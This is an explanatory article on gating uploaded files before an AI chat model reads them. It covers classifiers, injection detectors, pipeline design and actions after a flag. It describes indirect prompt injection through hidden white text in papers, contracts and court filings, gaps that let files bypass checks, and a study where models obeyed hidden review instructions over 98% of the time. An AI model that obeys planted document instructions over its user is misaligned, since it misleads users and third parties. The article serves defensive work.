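# Screening uploaded documents before an AI chat model reads them: how content-safety checks work and where they fail

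## Why chat systems check uploaded documents first

A document gate is software that checks an uploaded file before its content reaches a language model. Many chat systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, let users attach a contract, a thesis or a bank statement and ask questions about it. A common design converts the file to text, runs the text through a classifier (a model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories) and passes it on only if the classifier does not flag it. Operators screen files for two reasons. Some files contain material that an operator does not want its model to work on, such as hate speech. Others contain instructions intended to make the model follow them instead of the user's.

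### From upload to answer

A manager at a small firm might upload a supplier's contract as a PDF and ask whether the terms are fair. The system first extracts the text, and sometimes the images, from the file. It combines this material with the manager's question and the operator's standing instructions, then sends everything to the model as one long input. The model processes the input as tokens, which are units of text about four characters long in English, and produces its answer one token at a time.

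Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers, that most AI systems extract the stored characters from a PDF or Word file and treat colour, type size and position as secondary. These characters, called the text layer, may differ from what a person sees on the page. If a file contains white letters on a white background, the model reads them as ordinary text even though the manager can't see them. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page, would miss them too, but according to Sagin few systems rely on OCR alone when a file already has a text layer.

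Hidden text in the contract matters because the model cannot reliably treat everything in the document as material for analysis. The operator's rules, the manager's question and the supplier's clauses all reach it as text in a single input. Database engineers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no separation as firm as that. Developers mark off the parts of the input and train models to rank the user's words above a document's, but models sometimes fail to follow that ranking. A flat rule against obeying documents would not work either, because users sometimes want a document's instructions followed, as when they upload a form and ask the model to fill it in as the notes direct.

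CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, attributes the problem of hidden commands to language models' inability to distinguish system instructions from supplied data. Search Engine Journal reports a test by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, who put hidden instructions into 100 real papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them, producing 42,000 outputs. Instructions to judge the paper favourably worked more than 98% of the time on both systems, and so did instructions to refuse the review. These results show that current models don't reliably ignore such text. Peer review may be an easy setting for this kind of steering, since the model has to give an opinion anyway, so the rate may not hold for every task.

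In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, a solicitor's article on AI in litigation, Smith (2026) notes that some models combine the user's instructions and the uploaded document in a single prompt. The providers he spoke to said that their platforms treat uploads as untrusted reference data and have safeguards, but accepted that no system can certify a document as completely free of injected instructions.

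### Two dangers

The first danger is that an uploaded document contains harmful material. A user might upload a tract that calls for violence against a minority and ask for a more persuasive version, or attach sexual material about a real person and ask the model to continue it. The people at risk are outside the conversation. The user usually knows what the file contains and wants the model to work on it, so blocking the file goes against the user's wishes. The check also applies to users with good reasons for uploading such material, such as a historian with the same tract or a woman who wants help answering threats she has received.

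The second danger is prompt injection, which is text written to divert a model from its assigned task. In direct injection, the user writes the text. In indirect injection, someone places instructions in third-party content, such as a web page, email or document, so that a model reading it will follow them, and the user is normally the victim. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

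In an article for the Hungarian news site Infostart, Géza Sebestyén of Corvinus University describes how hidden text in a contract could distort an AI summary. A hidden passage might contain instructions for the model to leave out the automatic renewal and the high termination fee, and to rate the agreement as low-risk. The legal text would stay the same, but a manager short of time might read only the summary, and the loss would appear months or years later, when the firm tried to leave the contract. Sebestyén knows of no actual case, but says every component of the scenario exists separately.

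A malicious document can do more damage when the assistant can do more. A model that only writes text can mislead its reader, while one that can search mailboxes can also leak their contents. In 2025, researchers exposed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened the email. The flaw no longer exists, and Sebestyén reports no sign that anyone used it for mass theft.

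A user can put his own instructions into a file, hoping that the operator checks uploads less strictly than typed messages, and that is still direct injection. But hidden instructions usually come from someone other than the uploader, and this affects how the screening system should respond. It should refuse the user who uploads a violent tract, whereas a manager who uploads a doctored contract needs a warning that shows her the hidden passage. She also still needs the contract read.

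The two dangers also need different classifiers. A harm classifier scores text for categories such as hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. An injection detector checks whether text contains instructions aimed at a language model. A polite request to omit the termination fee contains nothing hateful or violent, so a harm classifier is unlikely to flag it.

### Scores, errors and unfinished checks

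A classifier typically returns a score, and the gate treats a file as bad if its score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text at once, so the system splits long files into chunks and scores each one.

Four figures describe how well a gate works, and an example shows how they relate. Suppose 1,000 files arrive in a day, 10 of them are bad, and the gate flags 28 files, including 8 of the bad ones.

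- The base rate is the share of all uploaded files that are bad: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. (Mohan Zhang and co-authors found hidden injections in about that share of 196,682 résumés, according to Search Engine Journal.)
- Recall is the share of bad files that the gate catches: 8 in 10, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that the gate flags: 20 in 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that are in fact bad: 8 in 28, or about 29%.

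Even with a false alarm rate of 2%, most of the files this check stops are harmless, because harmless files far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful files but also flag more harmless ones. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor who quotes only recall.

Some checks never finish, for example because the file is password-protected or the classifier times out. A system that fails open accepts the file anyway, which keeps the service running but lets the model read an unchecked file. A system that fails closed holds the file back, so a classifier fault blocks every file uploaded while it lasts.

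### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Search Engine Journal dates the first wave of hidden instructions in documents to July 2025, when Nikkei Asia found them in preprints on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The preprints came from researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, and the hidden text asked AI reviewers for positive reviews. It was meant to deceive referees who gave manuscripts to a chatbot instead of reading them. Zhicheng Lin, who later analysed the episode in *Communications of the ACM*, counted 18 manuscripts, with hidden text that ranged from blunt commands to long evaluation criteria made to look genuine. One author said the text was a trap for lazy referees. Lin rejected this for a good reason. A trap would tell the chatbot not to review the paper, whereas these instructions all served their authors.

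To catch students using AI, the historian Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University in Mississippi hid a sentence in white type in an online midterm question, asking for a senseless mention of Madagascar. SuperTalk's *Alcorn State professor uses hidden method to catch 32 students using AI* reports that, in a video of 20 July 2026, Gibson said 32 of his 35 students had failed that part of the exam. *Professor uses hidden word to detect AI use on midterm exam*, a local television report by Oswalt and Williams, says that chatbots could detect the hidden text when students copied and pasted the question. Although this text wasn't uploaded in a file, the mechanism is the same, because copying text, like extracting it from a file, picks up characters that readers don't see.

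The 32 out of 35 figure is not a success rate for hidden instructions, because this was not a controlled experiment and nobody knows how many students pasted the question into a chatbot. The other three may have written their own answers, or noticed the odd word and deleted it. Dagens' *Professor's secret AI trap catches 32 students* adds that the result does not show which chatbot the students used or whether it wrote whole answers, and that no one has independently checked the original files. HBCU Gameday's *At Alcorn State, AI isn't the enemy, students misusing it is* (2026) reports that Gibson changed one grade on appeal after a student explained that her device's dark mode had affected the display of the hidden text.

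On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, ruled in case 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130, a worker's claim for overtime and other pay. His two lawyers had put white text in the opening petition instructing any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The regional labour court that built Galileu, the AI tool in use there, described what followed in a statement, which AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces in translation. Galileu detected the hidden passages, alerted the user with the technical details and kept the passages out of its own processing. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding anything.

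A developer's praise of its own tool should be read with some caution, and Sagin credits the discovery to the judge. But the ruling also mentions the alert and the block, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*. The judge fined the lawyers about R$84,000, a tenth of the sum in dispute. They deny that they intended to manipulate a judge. In O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they say they aimed the text at the defence that opposing lawyers would write. By their account, the intended victim was an opposing lawyer who uploaded the petition to an assistant, the same situation as the manager with the contract.

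A technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) describes the risk as inherent in models that process content from users or third parties. Maia (2026) reported on 1 October 2026, in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, that a Supreme Court justice had fined another lawyer R$5,000, also for prompt injection.

The Connecticut case came to light without any software. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a suit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed papers in July 2026 with instructions in tiny white type telling any AI system to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. According to the court's order, quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, two of his filings seemed to have extra white space, and a closer look revealed the text. The law firm Alston & Bird dates the decision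 to 6 August and gives its docket number as AAN-CV-25-6066141-S. In extracts printed in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, the judge says that the court does not use AI to review filings, but that the attempt itself was wrong because any reader might have used such a tool. Elliott called the text an audit of the court's systems. The judge did not believe him and ordered him to file on paper from then on.

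404 Media asked ChatGPT to decide Elliott's motion. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when the journalists asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This suggests that crude instructions now fail some of the time, but it was one run on one document, the motion may have been weak anyway, and a model's account of its own processing is poor evidence of what influenced it. Smith advises lawyers to look for unexplained white space, tiny fonts and text that addresses an AI, but warns that more sophisticated injections will show none of these signs. The known cases therefore probably over-represent clumsy injections, and they can't be used to estimate how many files went unnoticed.

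## The steps from upload to model

When the manager uploads her supplier's contract, a document gate takes it through nine steps before the model receives any of it. The gate converts the file from raw bytes to text and attaches a verdict. Many faults in real systems arise because the text checked in one step differs from the text sent in a later one.

### One contract, nine steps

**Receipt and type check.** The system receives a file's bytes, name and declared type, and establishes the type for itself before passing the file on. The type determines which software opens the file. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends a list of allowed extensions, a size limit and a new file name generated by the application. It also warns against trusting the declared type, which is easy to fake. Model Armor, a Google service that screens prompts, answers and documents, does not work out the type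 itself. According to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, the caller must state whether a file is a PDF, a Word document or something else, or the request fails.

**Malware scan.** A scanner checks the same bytes for known malicious code. The UK Department for Education requires antivirus scans in its security standard for handling files. The scan should come before extraction, because a malicious file can exploit a bug in the software that opens it. The later checks are still needed because white text addressed to an AI is not malware, so the contract would pass the scan.

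**Extraction and clean-up.** Different extractors can turn the same file into different text, so the gate should extract once and keep the result. Clean-up then removes invisible characters and converts variant forms of a letter to a single form, so that the classifier receives ordinary words. Developers need to be careful about which invisible characters they remove, because a few are part of correct spelling in languages such as Persian.

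**Splitting and classification.** The cleaned text is split into chunks, each labelled with its position so that a flag can be traced to a page. The harm classifier and the injection detector then return a result for each chunk. Some services leave the earlier steps to the caller. The AWS reference page *apply-guardrail* lists text and images, but not PDFs, as inputs to Amazon's stand-alone check, so an application has to extract a PDF's text first. Google's Model Armor conveniently accepts the whole file, but the text Google extracts for the check may differ from the text the operator's own software extracts for the model.

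**Combining the results.** The chunk results become one verdict on the document. RubyLLM's *Moderation*, a guide to a programming library for AI models, describes a rule that flags the overall result if any input is flagged and keeps the highest score in each category. This rule suits documents because an average over 40 chunks would hide one bad sentence, but it makes long harmless files more likely to be flagged wrongly. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 4% of harmless 40-chunk documents.

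The verdict also needs a third value, incomplete, besides flagged and clear. Google Cloud reports whether all, some or none of Model Armor's filters ran, separately from whether any found a match. If only some ran, "no match" does not mean the file is clear, so the gate should record the check as incomplete unless another chunk or filter has already produced a flag.

**Action and hand-over.** The gate applies the operator's policy to the verdict to determine what happens to the text. If the policy allows the text through, the system should send the model the cleaned text that the classifier checked. If it sends the original PDF instead, the model's provider will extract the text again, and the verdict may not apply to the new extraction.

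In pseudocode, the whole sequence is short:

```
when a file arrives:
    if it is too large or its real type is not allowed: reject it
    if the malware scan does not come back clean: reject it
    text = clean_up(extract(file))
    check(text)

check(text):
    results = classify every chunk in split(text)
    if any score is above its threshold:  verdict = FLAGGED
    else if any result is missing:        verdict = INCOMPLETE
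    else:                                 verdict = CLEAR
    if verdict is not INCOMPLETE:
        store verdict under (hash(text), version of the check)
    return verdict

before the model receives text:
    verdict = stored verdict for (hash(text), current version)
    if there is none: verdict = check(text)
    if verdict is CLEAR: send rules + question + text to the model
    else: apply the operator's action for this verdict
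```

Some systems run the classifier and the model in parallel to save time, so the model may read a file before the classifier has finished checking it.

### Tying the verdict to the text

A system that stores verdicts under file names can apply an old verdict to text that no classifier has checked. This can happen when the supplier sends a corrected contract under the old name, or when a developer replaces the extractor and so changes the text extracted from every stored PDF. The pseudocode avoids this by storing each verdict under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If one character changes, the hash changes too, so the lookup finds no verdict and the gate runs the check again. The hash must be computed from the cleaned text rather than the file, because one file can yield several texts. If the model also receives page images, those need their own hashes and verdicts.

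Many programs resend the whole conversation with every request, so a contract uploaded with the first message reaches the model again with the tenth. *Guardrail Behavior*, a documentation page for the AISIX gateway, describes two settings for checking resent messages. By default, the gateway checks every message each time, so a single flagged passage keeps blocking later requests in the same session. The other setting checks only the messages after the model's last reply, but the gateway still forwards the older ones. Google Cloud similarly advises developers to submit only the user's latest message to Model Armor.

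Checking only the new messages is reasonable if the gate checked the old ones when they arrived and acted on the verdicts. It fails if the contract arrived while the gate was only logging verdicts, or if the user's program can rewrite the history it sends. With stored hashes, the gate can look up every document in the conversation and check only those without a current verdict.

A new classifier, threshold or list of categories also makes old verdicts out of date, so the pseudocode stores the version of the check next to the hash. AWS requires callers to name the version of the guardrail (its term for a configured set of checks), which can be a number or a draft. A numbered version is safer because a draft can change while its name stays the same. RubyLLM returns the guardrail's name and version with the result, so an application can store them. Re-checking a large library after every update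 would be expensive, but the gate can re-check each document when someone next uses it.

Many assistants answer questions by searching a library of files and adding a few matching passages to the model's input. These passages need their own check because they may not line up with the chunks that the gate checked, and some files may have entered the library by another route, such as an automatic copy of a shared drive. Google Cloud's *Overview* of Model Armor's integrations says that three of them also check retrieved material and block the request if that material breaks the operator's policy. Microsoft offers a similar check on whatever a tool returns to an agent (a model that can take actions). An operator that cannot check passages when the assistant retrieves them can instead check each one as it enters the library and store the verdict, provided that the search software returns the passages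 unaltered.

### Where to put the check

An operator can run the check in its own application, in a gateway that carries requests to the model, or inside the model provider's service.

The application has the original file and a record of who uploaded it. It can show the manager the suspicious passage and let her choose what to do. But it has to enforce the verdict itself, even when it uses someone else's classifier. Google Cloud explains that when an application calls Model Armor directly through its programming interface, Model Armor only detects problems. If the application doesn't act on the result, the contract still goes to the model. A firm with a dozen chat tools also has to build the check into each of them.

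A gateway is a program through which a firm's applications send their requests to models, so one check there can cover many applications. Bifrost is a gateway that can call Model Armor. According to Bifrost, the filters are configured on Google's side, while the gateway decides when to call the service and blocks or rewrites the request. NeuralTrust, which supplies a check for another gateway, LiteLLM, warns that requests sent directly to a model provider bypass the gateway and so go unchecked there.

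Safety checks can also miss uploaded files. An application can include a file's bytes in its request, or upload the file first and then refer to it by an identifier or web address. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* guide, the gateway scans PDFs and Office files included in a request but never receives the bytes of a file sent by reference. It blocks requests that refer to files this way by default, although an operator can choose to let the files through unscanned. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the AISIX gateway applies no checks to its file-upload route, whatever the operator has configured, and its usage records do not show that the check is missing. The page advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

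A gateway may not check documents even if the classifier behind it can read them. Most of Model Armor's ready-made integrations handle only text, and Google Cloud lists Gemini Enterprise as the only one that supports documents. A buyer should therefore test the gateway by sending a file exactly as the firm's own applications do.

A check inside the provider's service is the hardest to bypass, because every request to the model passes through it. It covers retrieved passages as well as uploads, and the provider can enforce the result before the model runs. But the provider receives one assembled input and may not know which part came from a document. According to Microsoft's configuration guide for its Foundry platform, developers must mark the document within the prompt before the detector for indirect attacks can check it as a document.

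Developers may also have to turn the check on. The default protections that Microsoft lists for the older version of its Foundry portal cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and attacks by the user, but not attacks in documents. Developers can also overlook that one setting overrides another. In Microsoft's system, an agent's guardrail entirely replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's settings for violent content no longer apply once an agent uses it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes floor settings, which reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements for every set of filters in a project.

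The application is usually the best place for the main check on uploaded files, because only the application has both the original file and a way to talk to the user. A check by the model provider is also useful because it can catch text that reaches the model by another route.

### What to do after a flag

Once a classifier flags a document, the operator has six main options.

| Action | What the model receives | What the user notices |
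|---|---|---|
| Log only | The whole document | Nothing |
| Annotate | The whole document | Whatever the application does with the finding |
| Remove the passage | The rest of the document | A notice, if the application gives one |
| Quarantine | Nothing until someone has reviewed the file | A delay |
| Ask the user | Whatever the user agrees to | A question, ideally with the passage shown |
| Block | Nothing | A refusal |

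Logging is mainly useful for testing. In Model Armor's "inspect only" mode, the service records what it found and lets the request continue. In "inspect and block" mode, it also returns a verdict to block, but the calling service is responsible for stopping the request. Google recommends starting with "inspect only", studying the logs and switching to blocking later.

This is sound advice as long as the test covers documents. LiteLLM's own logging mode for Model Armor skips documents included in a request, according to LiteLLM. An operator who tested a document gate with it would find no flagged files and might wrongly conclude that the uploads were clean. In Google's own mode, the operator must also turn on the separate logging service to have any results to study.

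Annotation lets the application decide how to handle a detected attack. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for prompt injection, has an "annotate" setting and a "block" setting. With both, the response shows whether the detector found an attack and whether the service filtered the content. Under "annotate", a suspicious contract produces "detected: true" and "filtered: false". Microsoft gives an example of this result for an attack in a user's own prompt. The finding arrives with the model's answer, so the application can add a warning or withhold the answer. But the model has already read the contract, which matters most if it can also send emails. For agents, Microsoft offers only the setting that annotates and blocks.

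Removing the injected passage is often the most helpful response, and Galileu did this in the Brazilian labour case. Not every service makes this possible. Model Armor returns findings for a document but no cleaned copy, so LiteLLM blocks the whole request even if the operator has asked it to mask sensitive content. Some file-cleaning services recommend changes to a file, but LiteLLM blocks those files too by default, according to its *Prompt Security* guide.

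An application that holds the extracted text can cut the passage if the classifier identifies the chunk. The shortened text has a new hash and needs a new check. The application should tell the user what it removed, because a false alarm could delete a genuine clause and leave her with a summary of an incomplete contract. LiteLLM handles batch files, which contain many separate requests, similarly. It can drop the requests that a guardrail flags, but if it can't reach the guardrail, it refuses the whole file rather than silently discard uninspected data.

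Quarantine holds the file until a person has looked at it. RubyLLM gives a small example that marks a flagged photo for review instead of deleting it, and suggests keeping content pending when a check fails. Quarantine works for a service whose users can wait, but makes little sense for a chat tool that is supposed to answer within seconds. It also needs reviewers, who will end up reading private contracts and medical letters.

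Microsoft (2025) lists user consent among its measures for limiting the damage from indirect prompt injection. With a doctored contract, the application could show the manager the hidden passage and offer to continue without it. She has good reason to choose carefully. Asking for consent would not stop someone who uploads a violent tract, because that person would simply agree to continue. Users also stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. At a precision of 29%, as in the earlier example, about seven in ten warnings would concern harmless files.

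Blocking is the safest choice for the model and the simplest to build, but from a bare error message the manager would not learn that her supplier has hidden text in the contract, and she may upload it to another tool. A very detailed message could help someone who is testing the gate adjust his file. By default, LiteLLM leaves the classifier's raw response out of the error it returns. A good compromise is to show the user the flagged passage and the reason for the flag, but keep the scores and thresholds private.

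The operator can vary the action by flag, blocking material that the harm classifier flags with high confidence, quarantining less certain cases and removing injected passages.

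## Choosing what the classifier looks for

Vendors sell both harm classifiers and injection detectors under names such as "guardrail", "moderation" and "safety filter", so a product's list of categories shows what it checks for more reliably than its name does.

### How a harm classifier works

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a harm classifier that accepts text or images and returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category on a fixed list. Each score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. The model also returns a yes or no for each category and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and almost zero for everything else, and the overall flag is on.

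That result is correct, because OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. But the score only reflects what the picture shows, so a historian and an admirer of massacres could both upload it and get the same score. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and not to block content automatically.

Categories differ between vendors. Google Cloud's Model Armor covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and child sexual abuse material. It has no category for depictions of violence, and it defines dangerous content as content that promotes harmful activities or gives access to them. Going by the vendors' definitions, a newspaper's account of a massacre should trigger OpenAI's classifier but not Google's. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists Amazon's categories as hate, insults,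 sexual content, violence and misconduct.

Some categories suit a chatbot's answers better than a user's files. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists eleven categories, including one for detailed or tailored legal advice and one for personal details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. A solicitor's letter would match the first, and nearly every signed contract would match the second. An operator who screened documents for all eleven would block much of what an office uploads. Mistral lets developers disable a category or select only the ones they want.

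A score of 0 can also mean that the classifier did not check the category. OpenAI's classifier checks images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but it checks only text for hate, harassment and illicit advice. A scanned page sent as an image scores 0 for hate whatever is printed on it. The gate should therefore run OCR on scanned pages and submit the text as well.

### How an injection detector works

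To build an injection detector, developers usually collect injections and ordinary texts, label them, and train a small language model to tell them apart. The detector returns a single probability that a text is an injection. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors this way on 27,093 examples, about half of them injections. The injections ranged from blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions to invented context that steers a model without an explicit order. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector listed in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a chat model has.

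Injections in documents can serve many purposes. Microsoft lists ten classes of document attack for Prompt Shields, and six of them describe what the injected command is for:

- **Manipulated content:** falsifying, hiding or promoting particular information.
- **System access:** creating a back door or gaining privileges.
- **Information gathering:** reading, changing, deleting or stealing data.
- **Availability:** making the model unusable, blocking one of its functions or forcing it to give false information.
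- **Fraud:** cheating the user out of money or passwords, or acting for her without permission.
- **Malware:** spreading malicious software, for example through links.

The other four classes are techniques that Microsoft also lists for attacks by users: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoded text. The supplier's hidden passage about the termination fee would count as manipulated content. Microsoft's example, which is similarly mild in tone, is a document containing a request to post on the company blog that the firm's security has been breached.

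Not every vendor's definition covers documents. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as prompts from users. It explains that an attack can look just like a developer's own instructions, since both may begin by telling the model what kind of expert it is, so developers must put tags around the part of the input that the filter should examine. In Amazon's basic calls to a model, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing without tags, although the harm filters still check the whole input. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, once a developer uses tags, neither kind of filter processes text outside them, so tagging only the manager's question leaves the contract unchecked.

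None of OpenAI's 13 categories is for prompt injection. Mistral has a jailbreaking category, for attempts to get around a model's safety rules or intended behaviour. The definition doesn't make clear whether that covers a request to praise one supplier, so an operator would have to test it.

### Five documents, two checks

Suppose a council uses an assistant to compare bids for road repairs, and one bid politely asks any AI reviewer to rank it first. A harm classifier correctly scores the request as clean. A stricter threshold would not help, because the classifier has no category for text that tries to instruct a model. An injection detector looks for such instructions, but it is not designed to flag a tract that calls for violence against a minority, because the tract is written for human readers and gives no orders to a model.

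Harm classifiers missed most injections in two tests. In *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), Meta's harm classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught 28% of them. A smaller version caught 42% in Shire and Kim's test. Llama Guard probably caught some injections because they also asked for harmful material, which the polite bidder does not.

The table shows what the two checks should return for five documents.

| Document | Harm classifier | Injection detector | Right action |
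|---|---|---|---|
| War report describing killings | Violence, if the list covers depictions of it | Clean | Let it through |
| Threatening letter submitted as evidence | Threats or harassment | Clean | Decide by what the user asks for |
| Machine manual full of commands | Clean | Clean | Let it through |
| Training handout that quotes an injection | Clean | Ideally clean, but a flag is likely | Show the user the passage and let her continue |
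| Bid that addresses an AI reviewer | Clean | Flagged | Remove the passage, tell the user and assess the rest |

A classifier can correctly label a war report as violent even though the report should not be blocked. Blocking everything in the violence category stops journalists, historians and asylum lawyers from submitting such documents. The operator can instead record the violence label without blocking the document, and still block incitement and threats.

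The threatening letter is harder to classify because a victim's copy and the sender's draft contain the same words. The victim may want a translation or help with a police statement, while the sender may want a more frightening version. A score based only on the letter can't distinguish these users, so the gate also needs to consider the request.

A machine manual can contain commands to disconnect the power, override a lock or ignore a warning light during start-up. The detector should classify the manual as clean because these commands are meant for a technician rather than the chat model. To do that, it has to identify who the commands are for.

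The training handout quotes an injection so that staff will recognise one. Flagging it is understandable, because the chat model might follow the quoted words. Removing them would defeat the handout's purpose, so the application should show the user the passage and, if she continues, mark it as quoted material in the model's input.

Both checks return the right result for the bid, but the council officer, like the manager with the contract, still needs a warning and an assessment of the rest of the document. The application should keep the original file because it may become evidence in a dispute.

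### Harmless text with suspicious words

Detectors often flag documents like the manual and the handout. The word "ignore" is much more common in injections than in ordinary requests, so a detector can do well in training by reacting to the word alone. Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code. A detector from the security firm ProtectAI gave most of its attention to "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

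To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences on which every flag is a false alarm. They ranked words by frequency in injections and in harmless text, and picked those that ranked much higher in injections. A language model removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote the set's 339 sentences, each containing one, two or three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

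| Detector | Injections caught | Ordinary harmless text flagged | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta's first version) | 97% | 73% | 99% |
| Deepset | 92% | 66% | 95% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 49% | 14% | 43% |
| Lakera Guard | 53% | 9% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 79% | 9% | 13% |
| InjecGuard | 77% | 14% | 13% |

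The first three detectors caught over 90% of injections, but they also flagged most ordinary text, so their flags carried little information. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, almost never reacted to trigger words, mainly because it rarely flagged injections of any kind. A buyer who sees only one of these columns could choose a useless detector.

To build their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu first trained an ordinary version and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with the examples added. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of injections caught rose from 76% to 77%.

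These figures probably overstate how well InjecGuard performs. The same small model generated both the extra training examples and the test sentences, from one to three suspicious words at a time, so the detector was trained on text very similar to the test. Li and Liu also acknowledge that NotInject may understate false alarms in specialist fields such as healthcare and finance.

Shire and Kim's best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless text. But when they tried it on 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security and prompt design, it flagged 31% of the 872 from public collections and 48% of the 600 written specially for the test. Shire and Kim built these sets to provoke errors, so the figures do not predict the false alarm rate for everyday uploads, though a security team uploading its own training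 material might see similar rates.

One harmless request in the test was for help writing instructions that would make a legal research tool resist hijacking. The simplest detector, which weighs only words and word pairs, gave it an injection score of 0.85. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem for the best detector either, because in one training run it scored about a third of the difficult harmless texts at 0.9 or higher, as high as real attacks.

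Shire and Kim also tried retraining the detector with 419 harmless examples that used security language. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written texts but stayed at 31% on the public texts. The extra examples resembled the specially written texts, so the detector had mostly learned to accept that style. An operator who wants fewer false alarms on contracts should therefore retrain with real contracts, although Shire and Kim did not test whether closely matched examples would work.

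Two of the three detectors flagged about 25% of harmless passages from the European Court of Human Rights, but almost none of the harmless medical texts. The 25% is a rough figure because the rate for one of the two detectors varied widely between training runs. Even so, a law firm should not rely on a false alarm rate measured on general chat.

Some newer models react less to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several recent safety classifiers. Granite flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.5% of the latter, and two other models flagged nothing. Not all of these models specialise in detecting injections, so one that flags nothing on NotInject might still miss the council's doctored bid.

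Harm classifiers can have trigger words too. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in hateful training examples, the classifier may start to treat the names as hateful. To reduce this bias, OpenAI created pairs of sentences that differed only in their subject, such as a hateful sentence about an ethnic group and the same sentence, now harmless, about a black blanket. After OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples, an early version of its classifier raised its score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

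### Tests that keep the task

Real injections often appear inside text that fits the task, but many test sets use isolated sentences. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built attacks and harmless prompts for six kinds of assistant: travel, shopping, films, shares, Covid and Python programming. Each attack starts with a normal request for that assistant, followed by a linking phrase and a malicious instruction. The harmless prompts have the same structure and contain trigger words, but end with a reasonable request. For example, a traveller asks for flights to Los Angeles, then adds that she wants no stopovers.

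ProtectAI's detector missed between 15% and 31% of the attacks, depending on the assistant. Its false alarm rate varied even more, from 27% for the programming assistant to 82% for the travel assistant. Meta's first Prompt Guard missed no attacks but flagged nearly every harmless prompt in five of the six settings. GPT-4o did better as a judge, missing 7% to 16% of attacks and flagging 3% to 13% of harmless prompts.

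Two of the other rows look suspicious and should not influence anyone's choice of detector. InjecGuard supposedly missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts in five settings. Reversing its answers would make it almost perfect, so swapped labels are a more likely explanation than a real failure. Fmops flagged nothing, although it had flagged most harmless text in Li and Liu's test.

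Kholkar and Ahuja trained their own detectors for three of the assistants. These missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most about 2% of harmless prompts. However, the training and test prompts came from the same process, which makes the task easier. The detectors also did worse than InjecGuard on NotInject. GPT-4o's results may also be too good, because it wrote much of the test material. Every attack came in a single user message, so CAPTURE did not test injections in documents. Its most useful finding for a document gate is that one detector can have very different error rates in different settings.

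### A small classifier or a general model as judge

Instead of training a classifier, an operator can give a general language model a written policy and have it judge each document against that policy. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends a fast, cheap model for this. Google claims that Gemini can recognise sarcasm and hate disguised as humour, apply an operator's own rules and exceptions, and explain its reasoning, but it gives no error rates to support this. Still, an operator can tailor a written policy to its own documents, whereas a small classifier is limited to the question it was trained on. For example, a council could tell the model that the files are bids and that a bidder may describe its work but may not instruct the reviewer.

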